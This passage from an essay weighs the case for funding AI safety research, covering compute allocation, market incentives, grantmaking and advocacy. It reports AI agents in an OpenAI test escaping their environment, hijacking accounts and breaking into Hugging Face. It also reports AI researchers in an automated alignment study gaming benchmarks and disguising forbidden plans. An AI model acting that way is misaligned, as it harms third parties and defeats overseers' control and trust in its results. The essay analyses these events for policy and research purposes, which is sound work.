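Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *K*, that lowers the danger at every later moment. The danger is multiplied by e^(−K), so a certain fixed amount of new knowledge always halves the remaining danger. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated computing power, for example when the company studies models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

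Giving safety research more computing power would leave less for serving customers. In the main case, a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. A constant safety share could then be 14.8% instead of 5%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 58%.

Spending the same budget early works better. The best plan of this kind that Gan found starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety research, returns to 5% halfway through the growth in capability, and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51%. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the later danger, and customers lose less from an early shift to safety research because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

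If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. This drop is much smaller than the one from 75% to 51%, but in both cases safety research removes about half of the accumulated danger. When that danger is very high, halving it still leaves a high probability of catastrophe.

These results depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% as given and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well, and also that the danger ends after the 18 months. In one version where the danger continues, a constant plan with the same budget leaves a 99.25% probability of catastrophe.

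The model is more useful for deciding where extra computing power should come from. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the point at which the company can give customers the chips that research no longer needs. In the main case, customers are therefore the better source, but capability research becomes the better source if it uses more than about 64% of the company's computing power.

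Anthropic's stock market filing suggests that it may be past that point. At least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This includes serving free users and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64%. Anthropic also estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026.

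### A third of research budgets

Bengio, Hinton and many other scientists (2023) propose a simpler rule in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. By Gan's summary, they call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

In Gan's starting split, safety gets 5 of the 55 percentage points that go to research of either kind, or 9%. His constant plan raises this to 23%, well short of a third. His early-spending plan begins at 40% or more and later falls to 9%. A rule requiring a third throughout would therefore set safety's share too low at the beginning of Gan's scenario and probably too high at the end.

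Jones's calculation can't be compared as directly with the proposal, because it gives a share of national income. If the companies doubled their capability budgets, the one-third rule would require them to double their safety budgets too, but Jones's figure would change only if the extra capability research altered the risk or the value of reducing it.

A regulator can apply the one-third rule without estimating the probability of catastrophe, and the rule keeps safety funding from falling further behind as companies grow. But it needs a definition of safety research, and a loose one would let a company get much closer to a third without starting any new projects.

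### What companies would pay for anyway

Some people think companies will fund enough safety research themselves, because customers don't want dangerous products. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* describes how Volvo saw that car buyers cared about safety while its rivals competed on engine power, and became one of the best-known car brands in the world. The article argues for incentives that would reward AI companies for competing on safety too.

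The history of cars also contains evidence against relying on buyers. In the 1960s General Motors put the safety campaigner Ralph Nader under surveillance, and its president had to apologise before the US Senate. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) says Congress passed a national vehicle safety law later that year, and concludes that regulation was what made cars safer.

Volvo's success is an especially weak guide to catastrophic risks because a seat belt protects the person who buys the car. An AI company has a reason to stop its assistant from making mistakes on tax returns, since users may switch to a competitor. It has much less reason to stop the assistant from helping someone attack a hospital, even if the attack would do far more harm, because most of the victims will never have been its customers.

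The threat of lawsuits only partly closes the gap between what a company would spend on safety and what everyone else would want it to spend. It can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. Even for smaller catastrophes, the damage can exceed what the company is able to pay. For example, a company worth $1 trillion might have a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. Its shareholders would gain from spending up to $10 billion to remove the risk, while everyone else would want it to spend up to $500 billion.

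Companies also have too little reason to pay for research that helps their rivals. A way to detect deception in any language model would benefit the whole industry, but the company that discovered it would pay the full cost. The essay *ai safety needs startups* accepts that markets price safety terribly, but argues that businesses may still be the best way to deliver it at scale because they have money and customers. This seems right for products such as monitoring software, which a company can sell to other developers.

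Donors should be reluctant to pay for work that companies need in order to sell their products, such as making chatbots more reliable, because the donation may only replace money the company would have spent. Research on harms to people who aren't the company's customers, and methods that any developer can use, are safer choices.

### People, ideas and grantmakers

Even if companies neglect the most important research, more money may not produce much of it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. For the group to give away $1 billion a year, each person would have to award $17 million to $33 million on average.

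Peter Favaloro makes grants for technical safety research at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Before the name change, he wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back its spending. He also said that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. The funder should hire more people to read applications if good ones are waiting, but if there are few good ones, it has to find or train people who could write them.

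Some evidence suggests that the queue was the bigger problem. Coefficient's technical safety team tripled its staff in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. If returns were logarithmic, an extra dollar at the 2025 level would buy less than a third as much as one at the 2024 level. But the grantmakers thought their grants had about as much impact per dollar as before. They were judging their own choices, and it was too early to know how most of the research would turn out, but their assessment is a reason not to assume that returns fall as quickly as the logarithmic curve implies.

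A lack of ideas doesn't seem to be the main constraint on safety research. Open Philanthropy (2025) requested proposals in 21 areas of technical research, including ways to stop users from bypassing a model's safeguards and many less familiar problems. It was especially eager to fund some areas and set a high bar for others. But the list doesn't show that enough people can do this research well, or that the results would prevent a catastrophe.

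More money can produce more researchers, but training them takes time. A student who starts a doctorate this year will probably finish in the early 2030s, while an experienced programmer might become useful within months. The best use of additional money may therefore be to hire a grantmaker or fund a place on a training course. A sudden increase in grants for existing groups would probably achieve less, because the same few researchers would receive more offers but have no more time to work.

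### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Money for safety can also help developers build more powerful systems, or more saleable ones, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compares dozens of AI models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on tests of general ability. On many of the safety benchmarks, more capable models scored higher, and so did models trained with more computing power. A company could therefore build a bigger model, see its safety score rise and claim progress in safety without having done any safety research. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

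The improvement may still be useful despite the correlation, because a model that understands a question better may give fewer dangerous answers by mistake. But developers already have strong reasons to make their models more capable, so a donor who pays for that improvement adds little. Ren and colleagues want the field to define safety research by goals that researchers can measure separately from general ability.

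Safety research can also speed up capabilities enough to cancel its benefit. Suppose a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, as McAleese guessed. A project that lowers it by 0.01 points but brings advanced AI forward by four days would then do slightly more harm than good, because everyone else loses four days of research. This is a reason to prefer research that is hard to turn into a better product, such as tests for dangerous behaviour, but not to avoid safety research altogether, since most projects will hardly affect when advanced AI arrives.

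Gan finds that planning depends on whether safety research also advances capabilities. In his main case, a regulator who must fix the division of computing power in advance loses at most 0.15 percentage points by not knowing how productive safety research is, as long as that research doesn't advance capabilities. The regulator can lose 5.9 points by not knowing whether it does. If safety research speeds up AI, customers lose less time waiting for better models, so the regulator could have set aside more computing power for safety research than it planned.

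### Research or advocacy

Other critics agree that AI is dangerous but want additional money to go to political advocacy. They argue that technical research now has plenty of money, while groups that lobby for AI laws struggle to raise any. American law prevents private foundations from funding political campaigns and limits their support for lobbying, so the biggest safety funders can't easily fund this work, though individual donors can. Some critics also worry that people who made their fortunes at AI companies will fund research that lets those companies continue rather than advocacy for laws that would slow them down.

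A small sum spent on advocacy can redirect a much larger one. The draft bill in Congress, for example, would give CAISI, the American testing centre, an extra $90 million a year. A $5 million campaign that made the bill six percentage points more likely to pass would bring in an expected $5.4 million in the first year, and more if Congress kept up the funding. Laws can also require a company to use a safeguard that already exists, which research can't do.

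Nobody knows whether a $5 million campaign would change a bill's chance of passing by six points, by half a point or at all. AI companies can spend far more than that on lobbying if they feel threatened, and a campaign that ties AI safety to one political party may make later laws harder to pass. Advocates also need workable policies to propose, and a law that requires companies to test their models for deception won't achieve much until researchers know how to run such tests.

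The case for advocacy is therefore strongest where a good safeguard exists but companies have no reason to adopt it. This also suggests that the argument from underfunding is too narrow when it recommends only research, because a donor who accepts all its premises about the danger could reasonably give the next dollar to lobbying.

### Buying research from AI

A study from August 2026 suggests a way around the shortage of researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to do the work of alignment researchers. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes to flatter them, and inventing claims that a source doesn't support. Claude had to find training methods that would reduce each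 behaviour in a small model.

Five AI researchers worked on each problem at the same time. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, they trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored it on three to five safety benchmarks. The AI researchers shared what they had learned and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

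Chen and colleagues designed the scoring to make shortcuts difficult. For each benchmark, they measured how far a method closed the gap between the original score and a perfect one. Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. They combined these results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark score unimproved. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

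The top method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, models trained with them did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. But the problems were far from solved, and for flattery, two runs of the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

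Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. Each had at least a year of experience and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The AI researchers beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. In new runs, starting the AI researchers from human ideas instead of letting them choose their own direction did not improve their results.

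The contest was unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. People in leading laboratories might also have produced better ideas with more time and stronger incentives.

AI researchers were still much cheaper than humans. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, compared with $150 an hour for a human. Five AI researchers working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, while one human working for eight hours cost $1,200.

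In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a test of the ten behaviours. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

A monitor found the AI systems doing the research cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the winning methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they warn that a model trying harder to avoid detection might cheat more successfully.

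Success on all ten problems could be measured quickly, which isn't true of many important safety problems. Nobody has a benchmark for a kind of misbehaviour that hasn't appeared yet. Other failures might appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each test would take much longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues think safety could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

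*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which AI systems doing alignment research produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A company could then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. This could happen even if the AI systems doing the research weren't trying to deceive anyone, because much alignment research involves judgments that are hard for people to check. More spending would make the problem worse if it produced results faster than people could check them.

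Money can therefore buy some, but not all, kinds of safety research much more directly than it could a few years ago. Suppose half the cost of a typical project is work that AI can do at $4 an hour instead of $150, and the other half is human judgment that costs as much as before. The total cost falls by only about half. If a funder could find enough people to provide the judgment, it could pay for nearly twice as many projects, which on the logarithmic curve is worth about one doubling of the budget.

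## How the premises combine and what else the case assumes

The premises fit into one formula for the number of lives that extra spending on safety research would save:

lives saved = P(A) × P(C | A) × N × r

Here P(A) is the chance that advanced AI arrives in a given period, P(C | A) is the chance of a catastrophe if it does, N is the number of people who would die, and r is the share of the risk that the extra spending removes. The timelines premise concerns P(A), the uncertainty premise mostly concerns P(C | A), and the underfunding premise concerns r.

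Suppose advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving in the next 20 years and would then have a 2% chance of killing all eight billion people. That makes 80 million expected deaths. Suppose also that the field spends $1 billion a year, and that doubling this for ten years would remove 1% of the risk. The extra $10 billion would then save an expected 800,000 lives, at a cost of $12,500 each. All these inputs are illustrative. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and it can't be used to value a world where everyone survives but people have lost control.

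| Change to the example | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800,000 | $12,500 |
| The chance of arrival is 10% | 160,000 | $62,500 |
| The field already spends $10 billion a year, so doubling costs $100 billion | 800,000 | $125,000 |
| Doubling removes 0.01% of the risk | 8,000 | $1.25 million |

A donor who could save a life for $10,000 through health care should choose health care in every row, though only narrowly in the first. The American government values a life at about $10 million, so it should be willing to pay more. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even if the government counted only American lives, it would pay about $290,000 per American life saved in the first row and $2.9 million in the third. In the last row it would pay about $29 million, which is more than the $10 million at which it values a life.

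### The input nobody has measured

Lowering the estimated chance that AI will arrive by a given date from 50% to 10% multiplies the cost per life saved by only five. Changing the assumption about how much research achieves can multiply it by a hundred. People argue most about when AI will arrive, although there is much less evidence about what research achieves.

Estimates of the risk itself also vary widely. As mentioned earlier, responses to Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI included estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%, which differ by a factor of almost four million. Discussion can narrow such gaps a little. According to 80,000 Hours, a group of superforecasters who considered the report in 2023 initially gave a median estimate of 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2070, and their combined forecast rose to 1% after they argued about it as a team. Carlsmith raised his own estimate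 from 5% to more than 10%.

There isn't even a comparable set of estimates for the effect of research. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ways to judge such spending. It rates randomised trials as impossible, since nobody can fund safety research in half of many worlds and compare the results. It rates Shapley values, which divide credit among everyone who contributed to an outcome, as "even more impossible". The review recommends measuring intermediate results instead, and using expert intuition only in moderation. For example, a funder could measure how often a new monitor catches a misbehaving model, but would still have to guess how much the monitor lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

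Judging by intuition, experts are fairly hopeful that the risk can be reduced. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely various risks were to have catastrophic outcomes. They put the chance for AI misalignment, meaning systems with goals that conflict with ours, at 17% if nothing changes and 9% if organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Those efforts would remove nearly half of the risk, about 50 times the 1% in the example. But they could include laws and changes in how companies work, so a donor can't infer from the figure what $10 billion of research would achieve.

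People who claim that the field is underfunded sometimes leave out how much risk each dollar removes. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* claims that funding should be more than a thousand times higher (an OOM is an order of magnitude). A reader replied that its summary seemed to leave this out. Jones is more careful, and says that heavy spending could be justified "depending on the effectiveness of such investment".

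In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 70% wanted safety research to be prioritized more than it was, but most also thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. If they are right, the field may well need more money, but each dollar will achieve less than it would on an easier problem.

### Several dangers in one number

The chance of catastrophe combines several different dangers. Garfinkel considered three: competition over AI could lead to a war between great powers, people could make bad decisions about AI that later generations can't reverse, and an AI system could cause a disastrous accident. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) gave at least six serious arguments for working on AI safety, any one of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest.

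Refuting one of these arguments therefore lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe, but not to zero. But when there are many dangers, research on any one of them removes a smaller share of the total risk. If accidents account for half the risk, a programme that removes 2% of the accident risk removes only 1% of the total, and it may do nothing to prevent a war.

Many estimates also assume that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that economists who study the risk, including Jones, make this assumption, and it examines what incentives such a system would have to help or harm humans. A system with the wrong goals might still find people useful, for instance while it depended on them for electricity and chips, so the chance of misalignment differs from the chance of catastrophe. But this usefulness would offer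 people little protection if the system stopped needing them.

### How the premises affect one another

Multiplying average values gives the right answer only if the inputs vary independently, and here they don't. Early arrival probably makes AI more dangerous but also leaves research less time to work. Forethought expects that if AI automates research soon, it will improve faster afterwards, which would give governments less time to react.

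Suppose the 50% chance that AI arrives consists of a 10% chance within five years and a 40% chance later. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 4% if AI arrives early and 1.5% if it arrives later, so expected deaths are still 80 million. If the extra research removes 0.2% of the risk in the early case, because most of the work is unfinished, and 1% in the later case, it saves an expected 544,000 lives.

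If ten percentage points of probability move from the later period to the earlier one, expected deaths rise by a quarter, to 100 million, but expected lives saved fall by about a tenth, to 488,000. If the research could remove 0.4% of the risk in the early case, the same shift would slightly raise expected lives saved. Whether short timelines strengthen the case for funding therefore depends on how quickly research produces results.

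Early arrival might also be less dangerous than this example assumes, because developers would probably still be using today's training method. Forethought notes that current systems learn from human writing before developers train them to behave well, so they start with a good understanding of human values. A system that had learned mainly by winning strategy games could be much harder to align.

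Uncertainty raised the average risk in the government's choice between research and health care, because a risk can't be below zero. The value of research can be negative, for example if it speeds up capabilities, so uncertainty about it doesn't have the same effect. If a programme has a 10% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 10% chance of adding the same amount, its expected benefit is zero.

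Research may also achieve least where the danger is greatest. Suppose aligning AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the chance of catastrophe after arrival is 0.4%, and the extra spending removes 1.9% of that risk. If it is hard, the chance is 3.6%, and the spending removes only 0.1% of it. The average risk is still 2% and the average reduction still 1%, as in the first example, but the programme now saves 224,000 lives instead of 800,000, at about $45,000 each.

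The third premise also tends to weaken as more people accept the first. Donors have given more as AI has improved, and the field is on course to receive $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion this year. At that level of spending, doubling the budget in the original example would cost $20,000 to $34,000 per life saved. Forethought expects governments and other donors to provide much more if AI takes another decade or two, which would make the world more likely to deal with the problem without today's donors.

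### Removing one premise at a time

The case doesn't depend on short timelines. The sceptic described earlier gave advanced AI a 22% chance of arriving within 20 years, which would raise the cost in the original example to about $28,000 per life. At a 1% chance, it would be $625,000 per life, and a donor would do much better to fund something else or save the money.

The case doesn't need deep uncertainty either. If researchers proved that the chance of catastrophe after arrival was exactly 2%, the calculation wouldn't change. Governments pay to inspect bridges even though engineers understand quite well how bridges collapse. Uncertainty matters mainly when the most likely estimate is very low. If researchers proved that the chance was 0.01%, the cost would rise to $2.5 million per life.

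Without the underfunding premise, there is still a case for taking the danger seriously, but the case for giving more money is weaker. In the table's third row, research is ten times as expensive when the budget is ten times as large. A government could reasonably respond to a serious, well-funded problem by checking whether it was spending the existing money well.

No similar adjustment can save the case if advanced AI can't do great harm or if research can't reduce that harm. Either would make one factor in the formula zero, however soon AI arrives and however little people spend on safety research.

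### Evidence from failures in 2026

A case for some kinds of safety research can also start from what AI systems have already done. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents downloaded private code. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to see how far the models could go, because it expected the test environment to contain them.

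There were signs before the July breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and begun probing the site by 13 May, which an independent researcher later discovered. In late May, an OpenAI team also noticed that models under test had reached the internet. OpenAI has since said that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and it called the breach a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

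These events are a reason to research how to contain and monitor AI agents, even without a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. We only need to expect that developers will keep building agents at least as capable as the ones involved. The damage also fell on another company, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and developers have too little reason to prevent harm to others.

They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. OpenAI had told the models to hack, and said they went to extreme lengths for a "rather narrow testing goal", looking for information that would help them cheat, according to KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents wanted lasting power or had a plan that would continue after the test. Breaking into one company's computers also takes far less capability than defeating everyone who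 would resist a takeover.

The breach should raise someone's estimate of the risk only to the extent that such breaches are more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that was never in danger. If they are twice as likely, someone who thought the risk was 2% should raise that estimate to just under 4%. If almost any company that tested hacking agents without safeguards would eventually have an accident like this, the estimate should hardly change.

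Research is also not the obvious remedy for everything that went wrong. Better detection might have caught the probing in mid-May. But a team saw in late May that models were reaching the internet, and the breach still happened weeks later. A clear rule about when to stop a test might have helped more than a new monitoring method.

### Attention to present harms

Many critics say the case draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and false information. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both.

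The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

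This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but a headline experiment can't show how a parliament uses its time or how a foundation divides its budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for signs of distraction in politics and found little. California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction objection is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction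 is possible. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before funding for AI safety grew so much. Risto Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, so a sceptic might want independent confirmation.

Some of the conflict comes from dividing the problems into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that these labels mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how distant its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. A program that governments use today could entrench an injustice for generations, which makes it near-term in one sense and long-term in another. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the division leads researchers to neglect such cases, as well as AI's effects on society over the next five to ten years.

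*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody builds a misaligned AGI. For example, if AI-generated lies make voters distrust all news, a government may find it harder to respond to a pandemic.

But donors still have to choose between projects. The same $1 million could pay to check whether a hiring program rejects disabled applicants or to study deception in language models, and few projects would do both. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that the people who decide which risk matters most tend to live in rich countries, while people in poorer ones may suffer more from AI already in use. This is a fair objection to treating extinction as the only risk worth funding, but it doesn't show that safety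 research is a bad use of money. That depends on how much good each project would do.

### Whether the argument serves AI companies

A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called talk of extinction a diversion by the same people who have put large sums into AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use such talk to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they are doing now.

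Some company leaders have given such warnings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It also reports that Elon Musk has suggested he joined the race because he thinks it would happen without him. Anyone who reasons this way can accept the whole case about danger and still conclude that the safest course is to build superintelligence first.

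The Hugging Face breach shows a subtler way that talk of dangerous AI can help a company. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told KTVU that describing the breach as an AI agent acting on its own deflected some criticism from OpenAI, even though people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, considered the attack almost entirely self-directed. Both can be right, because OpenAI was responsible for the test conditions even if nobody chose the target.

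Swoboda and colleagues doubt that warnings about extinction caused the boom in AI investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that exaggerating a danger is a risky way to avoid regulation. Their argument is persuasive about the origins of the boom, but a company can still benefit from a fear it did not create.

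Whether companies benefit has no bearing on whether the danger is real, but it should affect who receives the money and who checks the results. A programme that gives developers grants to test their own models benefits them much more than one that pays outsiders to test the models and publish their findings.

### Regulation and slower development

Another objection accepts the danger but holds that laws or a slower pace matter more than research money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is one proposal of this kind. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker also thinks people can simply decide not to build a malevolent, all-powerful computer, but he sees this as a reason that fears of one are easy to deal with.

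Swoboda and colleagues treat this as an argument about checkpoints, the moments when people could still step in. They doubt that anyone could rely on checkpoints after a superintelligence exists, such as cutting off its resources or shutting it down, because it might manipulate people or find other resources. The decision whether to build one is a more promising checkpoint. But the option not to build one won't last while several companies are racing, so Pinker's answer works only if something like a treaty or a law restrains them.

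In the original example, a treaty that halved the chance of advanced AI arriving within 20 years would prevent 40 million expected deaths in that period, 50 times as many as the research programme. A $10 billion campaign for the treaty would therefore prevent as many expected deaths as the research if it had only a 2% chance of succeeding. This comparison overstates the treaty's benefit, because it counts a delayed catastrophe as a prevented one. If AI arrived 20 years later and was just as dangerous, the treaty would have given people more time but removed none of the risk. A delay therefore works best together with research, and it would also postpone AI's benefits.

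Laws and research can support each other in the same way. Suppose a safeguard prevents 50% of accidents at the companies that use it, and those companies are responsible for 20% of the risk. It then prevents 10% of accidents overall. Research that made the safeguard 60% effective would raise the total to 12%, while a law that extended it to companies responsible for 30% of the risk would raise the total to 15%. If companies responsible for 90% of the risk already used the safeguard, it would prevent 45% of accidents. The same research would then add nine percentage points, and a law that covered the remaining companies would add five.
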